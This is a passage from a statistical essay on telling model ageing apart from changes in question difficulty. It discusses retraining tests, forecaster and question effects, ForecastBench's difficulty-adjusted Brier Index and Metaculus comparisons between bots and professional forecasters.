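| Relationship moved | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.125 | 0.085 | −0.045 |
| Noisier outcomes in A | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Broken input, repaired before refitting | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

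When the relationship changes, the second bracket is negative because the outcomes became easier to predict. A fourth score, the refitted model's score on the old data, helps explain a positive second bracket. In the harder mix, this fourth score is 0.17, the same as the old model's, because the right forecast for each kind of case has not changed. When all the probabilities become 0.3, it is 0.21.

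The comparison also separates the two cases that had identical terms in Murphy's decomposition. In both, the current model forecasts 0.3 for everyone and scores 0.21, either because an input has failed or because the inputs no longer carry any information. In the broken-input case, a model refitted after the team repairs the input scores 0.17. In the noisier-outcome case, there is nothing to repair, and a refitted model still scores 0.21. The team has to repair the input before refitting, because a model refitted to the broken input would also forecast 0.3 for everyone. It is worth trying the old model on the repaired input before retraining, since here it would also score 0.17.

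Refitting can't separate noisier outcomes from misrecorded ones, because the new model learns to predict whatever the records contain.

### What each bracket measures

In the first bracket, both models face the same cases with the same inputs, so the irreducible error cancels and leaves the old model's excess error minus the new model's. The second bracket compares different cases and equals

change in irreducible error + (new model's excess error on new data − old model's excess error on old data).

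It therefore measures the change in difficulty only if both models were equally close to the best possible forecast for their own periods. Neither model has to be perfect, because equal amounts of excess error cancel.

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that most earlier work tested models of different ages on a single fixed period. This design shows whether retraining helps, but measuring whether accuracy has deteriorated over time requires testing the same model on several successive periods.

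*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, used the fixed-period design. The researchers trained a separate version of a model to predict deaths on each year of admissions from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten versions on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, about 0.03 lower than the 0.878 of the version trained on 2017 data. The 2013 data gave the highest AUC, 0.881, so more recent training data did not always improve accuracy. These results don't show whether the patients of 2018 were harder to rank than those of 2008, because the researchers didn't test any version on the earlier patients.

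*Time Waits for No One!* (2021) defines ageing in language models as the first bracket. It compares each model trained on earlier or later data with one trained on data from the test period, then fits a line through the differences. The slope is the average performance lost for each step in time between training and testing.

### A drop in accuracy is a poor guide to retraining

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, estimated the first bracket for 242 medical outcomes, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal laboratory result. They used data from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict whether each outcome would occur in the next three months. For each outcome and year, they trained one logistic regression on that year's data and another on the previous year's, and compared their AUCs on held-out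 data from the later year.

In 98 of 1,010 comparisons (9.7%) between 2015 and 2020, the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant. Sixty-two of these 98 were in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people used healthcare.

Ji and colleagues also tried the more obvious test, which is whether last year's model had a lower AUC this year than last year. The two tests often disagreed:

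| | Newer model clearly better | Newer model not clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's AUC clearly fell | 37 | 35 |
| Old model's AUC did not clearly fall | 61 | 877 |

The obvious test missed 61 of the 98 cases in which retraining helped, and nearly half of its 72 alarms came when retraining made no clear difference. In one of these false alarms, for a blood-clotting test, the 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but the 2018 model did no better on the same patients. The drop may have been due to chance or to patients who were harder to predict, and retraining would not have reversed it.

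Colonoscopies in 2020 show the opposite problem. The share of patients having one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. Patients had become easier to rank, which hid that the 2019 model was out of date.

A gain from retraining doesn't always mean that patients or their care have changed. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function and recorded the results under a different code. The 2017 model for the old code could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be scored as wrong. When Ji and colleagues combined the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91. Care did change when Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, and the share of heart-failure patients who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%.

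A search for patient groups in which the old model had become worse than the new one found at least one in 93.0% of the comparisons. This suggests that an average over all patients can hide a lot of deterioration. But the search could use the outcome itself to define a group, so a hospital could not always identify the affected patients in advance.

The study used the AUC, so it would also miss a model that still ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities. For example, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score developed on a 2015 survey to surveys up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but there were 17.5% fewer attempts than the score predicted in 2017 and 2% more in 2021. Comparing Brier scores could detect such errors.

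### Ageing over longer periods

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained neural networks on data up to successive dates and tested each version on both earlier and later periods. One task was to classify the sex of students in 37,921 US high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The two most accurate convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, correctly classified about 92.8% of held-out portraits from the latest period in their training data. Their accuracy fell by nearly 14 points, to about 79%, on later periods. A small network without built-in assumptions about image structure lost only 7.1 points, but it started from 69.3%. In sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC.

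These losses reflect both the models' ageing and differences in how hard the portraits are, because the study subtracts average accuracy on later periods from average accuracy on the periods the models were trained up to. Suppose a model trained up to 1950 is right on 93% of portraits from 1950 and 79% of those from 1980, while a model trained up to 1980 is right on 88% of the 1980 portraits. Then 9 of the 14 lost points are due to ageing, and the other 5 are due to the 1980 portraits being harder. The study's full grid of results allows this comparison, although the later models had more training data as well as newer data.

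*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models that each learn from many time series had stable, and sometimes slightly better, accuracy when retrained less often. Retraining on a fixed schedule may therefore achieve little, and the first bracket can show whether it is worthwhile.

### Too little new data looks like noise

A refitted model needs enough recent cases to learn from. Suppose it estimates each group's probability from the frequency of the event among n recent training cases. Chance variation in that frequency adds q(1 − q)/n to the model's expected squared error, where q is the group's true probability. If every true probability is 0.3 and each group has 25 training cases, this adds 0.21/25, or about 0.008, so the refitted model's expected score is about 0.218 instead of 0.21.

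With only five cases in each group, the retrained model scores 0.252, slightly worse than the old model's 0.25. The first bracket is therefore close to zero, so the analyst would attribute the whole rise to harder outcomes, even though half of it was avoidable.

Training both models on the same number of cases reduces this problem. If the old model had also learned from only 25 cases in each group, it would have scored 0.177 on the old data instead of 0.17, and the second bracket would be 0.042, close to the correct 0.04. With a very large training sample for the old model, the second bracket would be 0.048.

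The opposite mistake is to give the new model more data than the old one had. *GraphCast* (2022) trained four versions of its model on weather data that began in 1979 and ended in successive years from 2017 to 2020, tested all four on 2021, and found that more recent data improved the forecasts. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) notes that in an experiment of this kind, extending the whole training set leaves the reason for the gain unclear. But GraphCast's longest training period was only 8% longer than its shortest, so sample size seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

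Sample size is a more serious concern in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), which used a learned model to guide ECMWF's physics-based model. Fine-tuning the learned model on data from 2016–2023 instead of 2016–2020 improved forecasts for 2024–2026 by up to 10%, but the longer period also contained 60% more data. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Training one version on 2016–2020 and another on 2019–2023 would have kept the amount of data equal.

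Training only on recent data can also make a model worse. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) tested models on US lung-cancer records. The coding of how far the disease had spread changed in the 1980s. When models were trained on a moving window of recent years, their AUC fell sharply once the window excluded data from before 1988, but models trained on the whole history avoided this drop.

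### Keeping the comparison fair

The old and new models should also be of the same type. In the lung and colon cancer data from that study, boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression when their training data were less than four years old, but did worse when the data were older. Replacing an old logistic regression with newly trained boosted trees would therefore mix the benefit of newer data with the benefit of a different method.

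New inputs cause a similar confusion. If only the refitted model had the blood test that splits group B, the old model would appear out of date by 0.08 even if the patients had not changed.

The most damaging error may be *leakage*, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) measured its effect in models trained on short windows cut from patients' recordings. One neural network had an error of 0.123 when the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random. The error rose to 0.139 when they prevented training and test windows from overlapping, and to 0.196 on patients who were not in the training data. The error of a persistence forecast hardly changed across the three tests, which suggests that the test cases were about equally hard.

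If an analyst tested the old model on patients it hadn't seen but trained the refitted model on some of those patients, the test would overstate the refitted model's accuracy. The old model would then seem more outdated than it was, and the outcomes would seem easier to predict. Keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set avoids this.

Leakage can also affect the old model's original score. *Caravan MultiMet* (2024) describes an archive of weather forecasts for research on rivers, including GraphCast forecasts for 2016–2023. An early version stated that the forecasts for each year came from a model trained only up to that year. According to a correction in November 2026, one version of GraphCast, trained on data up to 2021, produced all the forecasts for 2016–2022, so only 2022 and 2023 are fair tests. Someone tracking the forecasts' error could mistake the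 effect of reaching the end of the training data for a sudden loss of skill in 2022.

### Why a frozen learned model is a poor measure of difficulty

A frozen reference model trained on past data can come to fit new data less well, so its error can rise even if the outcomes have not become harder to predict.

In the two-group example, the crude frozen model forecasts 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B. When the true probabilities move to 0.2 and 0.9, the outcomes become easier to predict, but the crude model's error rises from 0.18 to 0.25 because its forecast for group B is now far too low. An analyst using it as a reference would wrongly conclude that the outcomes had become much harder to predict. The main model's skill relative to the crude model would rise from 0.06 to 0.16, even though the main model had gone out of date.

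Stock and Watson suggest refitting the reference each year on a moving window, which avoids this decay and keeps the training period the same length.

AI weather models can become outdated if they are not retrained. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) examined Nvidia's FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, both trained on data centred on the late 1990s. The models' forecasts of land temperatures for the northern winters of 2020–2025 were too cold and most resembled the climate of 15–20 years earlier. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet was 0.45 °C too cold on average, and 0.91 °C too cold for the hottest tenth of its forecasts. A persistence forecast matched the current average climate almost exactly.

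The size of the problem varies between models. In the same nine-day forecasts, Pangu-Weather was only 0.07 °C too cold on average. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) started several models from a simulated climate for 2049 and measured how quickly their forecasts cooled. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.07 °C a day and ECMWF's learned model AIFS by 0.04 °C, while GraphCast hardly cooled.

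A frozen physics-based system, such as the one behind ERA5, is usually a better measure of difficulty because it depends less on past statistical patterns. It still depends on them somewhat because its developers tune some parameters to observations.

### The narrowing lead of learned weather models

Haiden and colleagues found that learned models that had not been retrained had a shrinking lead over ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model is now slightly better than Pangu-Weather at forecasting upper-air conditions. It has been improving, which may explain some of what looks like ageing in the learned models.

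According to Haiden, the physics-based model's forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year on average, while AIFS has a further advantage of 10–15%. At that rate, the physics-based model would close the gap in roughly 10 to 16 years even if AIFS lost no skill with age. A large upgrade can narrow the gap much faster. The assessment published with Haiden and Chevallier's article also noted a small fall in the skill of AIFS and similar models over the previous 12 months. Weather that is harder to forecast could lower a model's own skill, but improvements to a competitor would not do so by themselves.

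ECMWF ran a more direct test before upgrading its forecasting system in 2026. It ran forecasts for the same two months from two sets of starting conditions, one from the existing system and one from its replacement (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). The upgrade reduced the physics-based model's errors. It made little difference to Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing version of AIFS got worse.

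The lead of those last three models therefore narrowed for two reasons. Both sets of forecasts covered the same weather, so neither harder weather nor a warmer climate can explain the models' losses. Their developers had fine-tuned them on data from ECMWF's earlier systems, which made them more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the starting conditions. The estimate of the actual weather used to score upper-air forecasts also changed, but surface forecasts, which ECMWF scored against weather stations, showed a similar pattern. ECMWF fine-tuned the next version of AIFS on data that included output from a prototype of the new system, and stopped running the external models.

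Ageing is harder to identify without a retraining test. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts from GraphCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's physics-based model at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022. All three models had their largest errors in 2020, which suggests that the year was hard to forecast. The paper found no steady increase in the learned models' errors relative to the physics-based model, and no significant difference between training and later years.

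The yearly figures are still consistent with some ageing. GraphCast's typical error exceeded the physics-based model's by an average of 0.02 metres per second in 2016–2017 and 0.05 in 2018–2022. For FourCastNet 3, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.09. These differences are small compared with typical errors of about 2.9 metres per second, and upgrades to the physics-based model could account for them.

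Comparing the learned models with a frozen physics-based system would help separate the explanations. If their lead over the frozen system stayed the same while their lead over the current one shrank, upgrades to the current system would be the likely cause. If both leads shrank, the learned models would probably be ageing. All the models would need to start from the same estimate of the current weather.

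## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A retraining test works because the old and new models can forecast the same cases. Forecasters of world events, such as elections, wars and product launches, often can't all forecast the same questions. People who answered questions in 2024 know the answers by 2026, and a language model released in 2026 may have learned them in training. New forecasters therefore start on new questions, and their raw scores depend partly on how hard those questions are.

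In the two-group example, if one forecaster answered the original mix of questions in March and another answered the harder mix in June, and both knew the true probabilities, they would score 0.17 and 0.21 respectively.

Brier scores can vary far more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variance in a panel of language models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The models may still differ in skill, and a small advantage shows up once luck averages out over many questions. But when two models answer different questions, a slightly easier set can outweigh that advantage.

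*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by picking easy ones. Developers of AI forecasters have a similar problem when they change a system between tournaments. FutureSearch, a company that builds such systems, says that the news, the mix of questions and the competing bots all change between seasons, and that developers can't rerun last quarter with the old prompt.

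### Forecaster effects and question effects

The usual remedy is a two-way model, which treats each score as a sum:

**score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise.**

The forecaster effect is the forecaster's typical error, and the question effect is how much harder or easier the question is than the others. The noise is the remaining error, specific to one forecaster's answer to one question. It can be large even for a single system. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran an AI agent five times on whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. One run gave a probability of 0.28, for a squared error of 0.08, while the average of the five forecasts was 0.57, for a squared error of 0.32.

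An analyst can estimate the forecaster and question effects by least squares. The data determine only differences between forecasters, because adding 0.05 to every forecaster effect and subtracting it from every question effect leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst must therefore choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty of the first round.

An example with two rounds of questions shows how the model links forecasters who answered no questions in common. The question effects are averaged over each round.

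| | Round one | Round two | Adjusted to round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |
| Bridging model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| New model | – | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The bridging model answered both rounds, and its score was 0.06 worse in the second. If its skill did not change, the second round was 0.06 harder. The new model's adjusted score is therefore 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. Its raw score is 0.07 worse than the humans', and its adjusted score is 0.01 worse.

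### What the chain assumes

The question sets must be connected, meaning that a chain of shared questions links every pair of forecasters. Without the bridging model, the scores of 0.08 and 0.15 could not show whether the new model was much weaker than the humans in an equally hard round, or as good as them in a round that was 0.07 harder. Longer chains are less precise because each link adds chance error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.01, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.02, twice the gap in the example.

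The bridging model must also have constant skill. An unchanged language model has less information about current events as its training data age. If ageing accounts for 0.02 of the bridging model's rise, the second round was only 0.04 harder, and the new model's adjusted score is 0.11. An ageing bridging model therefore makes newer models look better than they are. A bridging system that its developers keep improving has the opposite effect.

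Finally, the model assumes that a harder question raises everyone's error by the same amount. This holds for irreducible error, which is the same for all forecasters with the same information, but it can fail for excess error. Suppose a bridging model in the two-group example correctly forecasts 0.1 for group A but forecasts 0.3 instead of 0.5 for group B. Its score rises from 0.19 to 0.24 when group B grows from half of the questions to three quarters. The chain would therefore adjust scores by 0.05, although the new questions are only 0.04 harder. A new model that forecasts every probability correctly would score 0.21. Its adjusted score would be 0.16, which is better than the best possible score of 0.17 on the first set.

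Researchers can remove irreducible error directly if they create the world being forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on questions about simulated worlds and scores them on excess error alone. Some questions are still harder than others: three families, including whether any city would be destroyed, made up 9% of the questions in one set but 14% of the total excess error.

The choice of questions can reverse a ranking even with the noise removed. Suppose that a type of event happens 20% of the time on average, but the organisers select questions so that their true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows the average and always says 0.2 has an expected excess error of 1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)², or about 0.173, by a formula in *ForecastBench-Sim*. Someone who always says 0.5 has an expected excess error of only 0.083. Adjusting for difficulty would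 not help the better-informed forecaster, because both answered the same questions.

### Peer scores, ratios and item response models

Peer scores compare each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the question's average Brier score from each forecaster's. In the two-round example, the averages are 0.10 and 0.165, so the humans score −0.02 and the new model −0.015. The gap between them is 0.005 instead of 0.01. The bridging model appears to improve from 0.02 to 0.015, but only because its second opponent was weaker than its first. A peer score adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but not for the strength of the peers, whereas the two-way model estimates both together.

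*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* also divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each question. This stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the result, but it works badly when few forecasters answer a question. With two forecasters, the winner gets the same standardised score whether it won by 0.001 or by 0.5.

Ratios are often more suitable than differences for comparing forecasts of quantities. An error of 100 deaths means much more in a small state than in a large one, so subtracting errors would give the large states most of the weight. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams, some of which joined late or covered only certain states. Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared the teams in pairs, dividing one team's average error by the other's on the forecasts that both had made. A team's relative score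 is the geometric mean of its ratios, divided by the same figure for a simple baseline model.

In the two-round example, using ratios instead of differences changes the new model's equivalent round-one score from 0.09 to 0.10. The humans' error was 0.08/0.12 = 0.67 times the bridging model's, and the new model's was 0.15/0.18 = 0.83 times, so the new model's error is 1.25 times the humans'. With only one bridging model, we can't tell from the scores whether harder questions add to errors or multiply them.

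Item response models, which come from educational testing, are more flexible. In a common version, the probability that someone answers a test question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance whatever the slope. Someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance if the slope is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. The second question therefore separates strong candidates from weak ones more sharply.

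*An IRT forecasting model* links this approach to proper scoring rules so that it works for probability forecasts. The paper criticizes average Brier scores because they depend on which events each forecaster chose, and it estimates expertise and the features of each event together, on one scale. Merkle and colleagues also developed item response models for a geopolitical forecasting tournament, where people answered different questions at different times. Giving each question its own slope relaxes the assumption that difficulty affects everyone alike, but it requires more answers per question and can't connect forecasters who have no chain of shared questions.

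### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia.

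At first the benchmark ranked forecasters by raw Brier scores, which was fair because they all answered the same questions. Once new models began answering later rounds, the institute introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The score uses a two-way model to estimate the difficulty of dataset questions. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price, so the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus that of the market price, which serves as a reference forecast.

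The benchmark's technical report, *Updated Ranking Methodology*, tested the adjustment on simulated data, and Dominus (2026) gives the results in *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis of the benchmark. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Some of the simulations included questions that were hard for the market but easier for the forecasters, or the reverse. The results are good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting, but simulations can't show how much question difficulty differs between real markets and forecasters.

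As a safeguard against outdated models distorting its difficulty estimates, the benchmark stops using a language model for them more than a year after the model's training data ends. It also waits 50 days before ranking a new system on the main leaderboard. According to Dominus, the technical report found that even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter for market questions stayed there.

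In the first results with the new method, from 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. They had answered none of the same questions, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

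GPT-4.5's score on market questions also partly reflected the market's accuracy. Its prompt included the market price from about ten days before the deadline, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. The forecaster effect covers everything a system brings to a question, including information in its prompt, so a good adjusted score does not necessarily mean good judgement.

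Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helped by comparing cases in which the benchmark ran the same model on the same questions with and without it. On the leaderboard's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who submitted the displayed price would have scored 70.9. In August 2026, three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored 70.9 or lower on market questions.

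### Parity with humans from 2024

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters still had a large lead on market questions in April 2026, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best from Cassi AI and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

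The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the extrapolation from then "grows less reliable over time". It also noted that unresolved questions could shift the results. Because the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, the institute considered the evidence more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and the company cites experimental evidence that teams do better than individuals. It also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really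 dataset questions.

The company has a commercial interest in people remaining better than AI. Its own comparisons for clients favour superforecasters, but it admits that the sample is small. Its point about teamwork is still reasonable. If superforecasters do better in teams, the benchmark understates what they can do, and adjusting for question difficulty would not correct that.

The age of the human forecasts creates a different kind of problem. Their accuracy on the 2024 questions won't change, but it is hard to compare with the accuracy of AI systems on the questions they answered in 2026. For market questions, each can be measured against the market. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's on their questions, and Cassi's was 0.0220 lower on its questions. Concluding that Cassi is slightly better requires assuming that markets were equally skilled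 in both periods. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders use AI, beating them by 0.0220 takes more skill than it would have then, and if they have become less accurate, it takes less.

A new round with superforecasters would allow a direct comparison on current questions. The institute promised one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects a similar one-off exercise to help only temporarily. The new link would indeed age like the old one, but repeating the exercise every year or two would keep the chain of comparisons short.

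### An index that fell with no forecast changed

In March 2026, ForecastBench switched from Brier scores to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The index is easier to read because higher is better. Kučinskas and colleagues first stated in the post that it was also strictly proper, but they soon withdrew that claim. With a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which is not a proper score.

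The index has a further complication when the scores are adjusted for difficulty. An adjusted score on market questions can be negative, since it is a difference from the market's error, and a negative number has no real square root. The benchmark therefore adds an anchor, the market's average error over all the resolved market questions, before it takes the root. Dominus calculated that the anchor was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters' index was therefore

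100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April. They had made no new forecasts since then, and their adjusted score was essentially the same. But the anchor had risen by 36.9% as harder questions joined the pool, and that alone lowered their index by 4.7 points.

The last column of the following table, calculated from Dominus's figures, shows what the August scores would have been with April's anchor of about 0.056.

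| Brier Index on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 | August, with April's anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Leading AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 | 81.5 |
| Market price on the forecast's due date | 76.3 | 72.3 | 76.3 |

With a constant anchor, the superforecasters' score doesn't change and the leading AI score rises by 5.7 points. In the published figures, the leading AI score rises by only 0.8 points, which makes it look as if AI overtook the superforecasters mainly because they got worse. Part of the 5.7-point rise may be luck, and the leading system in August was newer than the one in April.

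All forecasters on a given day share the same anchor, so moving it changes the gaps between their index scores but not their order. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, although the difference in squared error was still 0.0173. Plots of the benchmark over time should therefore use the adjusted Brier scores, or old index values recalculated with the current anchor.

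### Whether difficulty affects everyone equally

Subtracting the market's error is fair if a question that adds 0.1 to the market's error also adds 0.1 to everyone else's. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only about two thirds of a unit.

Suppose the market's average error is 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.15 on another. The average forecaster's error would be about 0.067 higher on the second set, but the adjustment would subtract an extra 0.10, so her adjusted score would improve by about 0.033 just because she answered the harder set.

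The regression alone is not conclusive, because the market's error depends on luck as well as difficulty. Suppose that, on the same question, the market gives an event a probability of 0.1 and a more cautious forecaster gives it 0.2. If the event does not happen, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. If it does, they are 0.81 and 0.64. The outcome changes the market's error by 0.80 but the forecaster's by only 0.60, three quarters as much. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from cautious forecasts and surprising outcomes.

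A second check avoids this problem by grouping questions according to how close the market price was to 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference between these two groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A system's adjusted score can therefore depend considerably on its mix of questions.

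The bias seems to have little effect on the comparison with humans. Among the 90 entries that were at least roughly as good as the market, the difference between the extremes was only 0.013. When Dominus used those entries to correct for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their adjusted score moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Chance is a much larger source of uncertainty, because the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved ones.

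### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids having to estimate how hard questions are by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions in a tournament for bots. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, mostly by taking the median.

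Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. With 173 bots to choose from, picking the ten best on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions and made the bot team look better than it was.

The teams' head-to-head score is based on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, it equals 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the event happens after the bots said 0.6 and the professionals 0.7, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15. Because the score compares two forecasts of the same outcome, the question's difficulty cancels, and the comparison needs no bridging model or market price.

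Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average in each season with a professional team:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals ahead by a statistically significant margin |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
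| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 99.7%. The summer result, published in December 2026, has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the data are compatible with a modest lead for either team.

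Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so only the best systems matched them. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but these results support "equal" more than "beat".

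Pairing makes the comparison fair within each season, but the questions differ between seasons, so the narrowing gap could in principle reflect a change in the kinds of question. In spring 2026, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numeric ones (+3.47). A season with more numeric questions would have produced a closer result, or a win for the bots, without any change in skill.

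A change in the mix of question types can't explain most of the improvement, because the bots' scores rose on all three types. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in spring 2026. Still, an improvement on every type is more convincing than a change in the overall average.

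The questions could also have become easier within each type. When the answer is almost obvious, both teams give it a high probability and the gap between them is close to zero, so a season of easy questions makes unequal teams look alike. Judging by the confidence intervals, the standard deviation of the gap across questions was about 18 points in spring 2026, down from about 42 a year earlier. This drop could have occurred because the bots learned to forecast like professionals or because the questions left less room for disagreement.

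A paired score also can't show which side changed. The gap between the bots and the professionals would narrow if the bots improved, if the professionals did worse, or if Metaculus recruited a weaker team. Keeping some of the old bots running unchanged would help distinguish these causes. If the new bots beat the old ones on the same questions by about as much as the gap had narrowed, improvement in the bots would probably explain the change, unless the old bots had gone out of date.

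Metaculus does something similar with its own bots, which use nearly the same prompt every season but run on newer language models. One bot came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the second quarter. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten. Since the models behind them had been improving, other developers' bots had probably improved faster.

Many bots skip questions, so ranking them brings back the problem of unequal question sets. Metaculus ranks bots by total peer score instead of average, which rewards them for answering more questions and stops a bot from winning on a few lucky answers. In spring 2026, winstonBot's average would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 137 questions and came 21st. The total therefore measures participation as well as skill. A developer who wants to know which system forecasts best can compare their scores on just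 the questions that all of them answered. FutureSearch did this with nine AI agents on 1,430 questions, and 14 of the 36 pairwise differences were still not statistically significant.

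## Telling a change in performance from chance

A model's average score changes every quarter even if the model, the cases and the true probabilities all stay the same. Analysts need to know how large these chance movements are before they look for the cause of a rise. The usual measure is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an observed average and its expected value.

### How far a score moves when nothing has changed

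In the two-group example, a correct model's squared error is always 0.25 in group B. In group A it is 0.01 for the nine cases in ten without the event and 0.81 for the tenth. The average error is 0.17, and the average of the squared errors' own squares is

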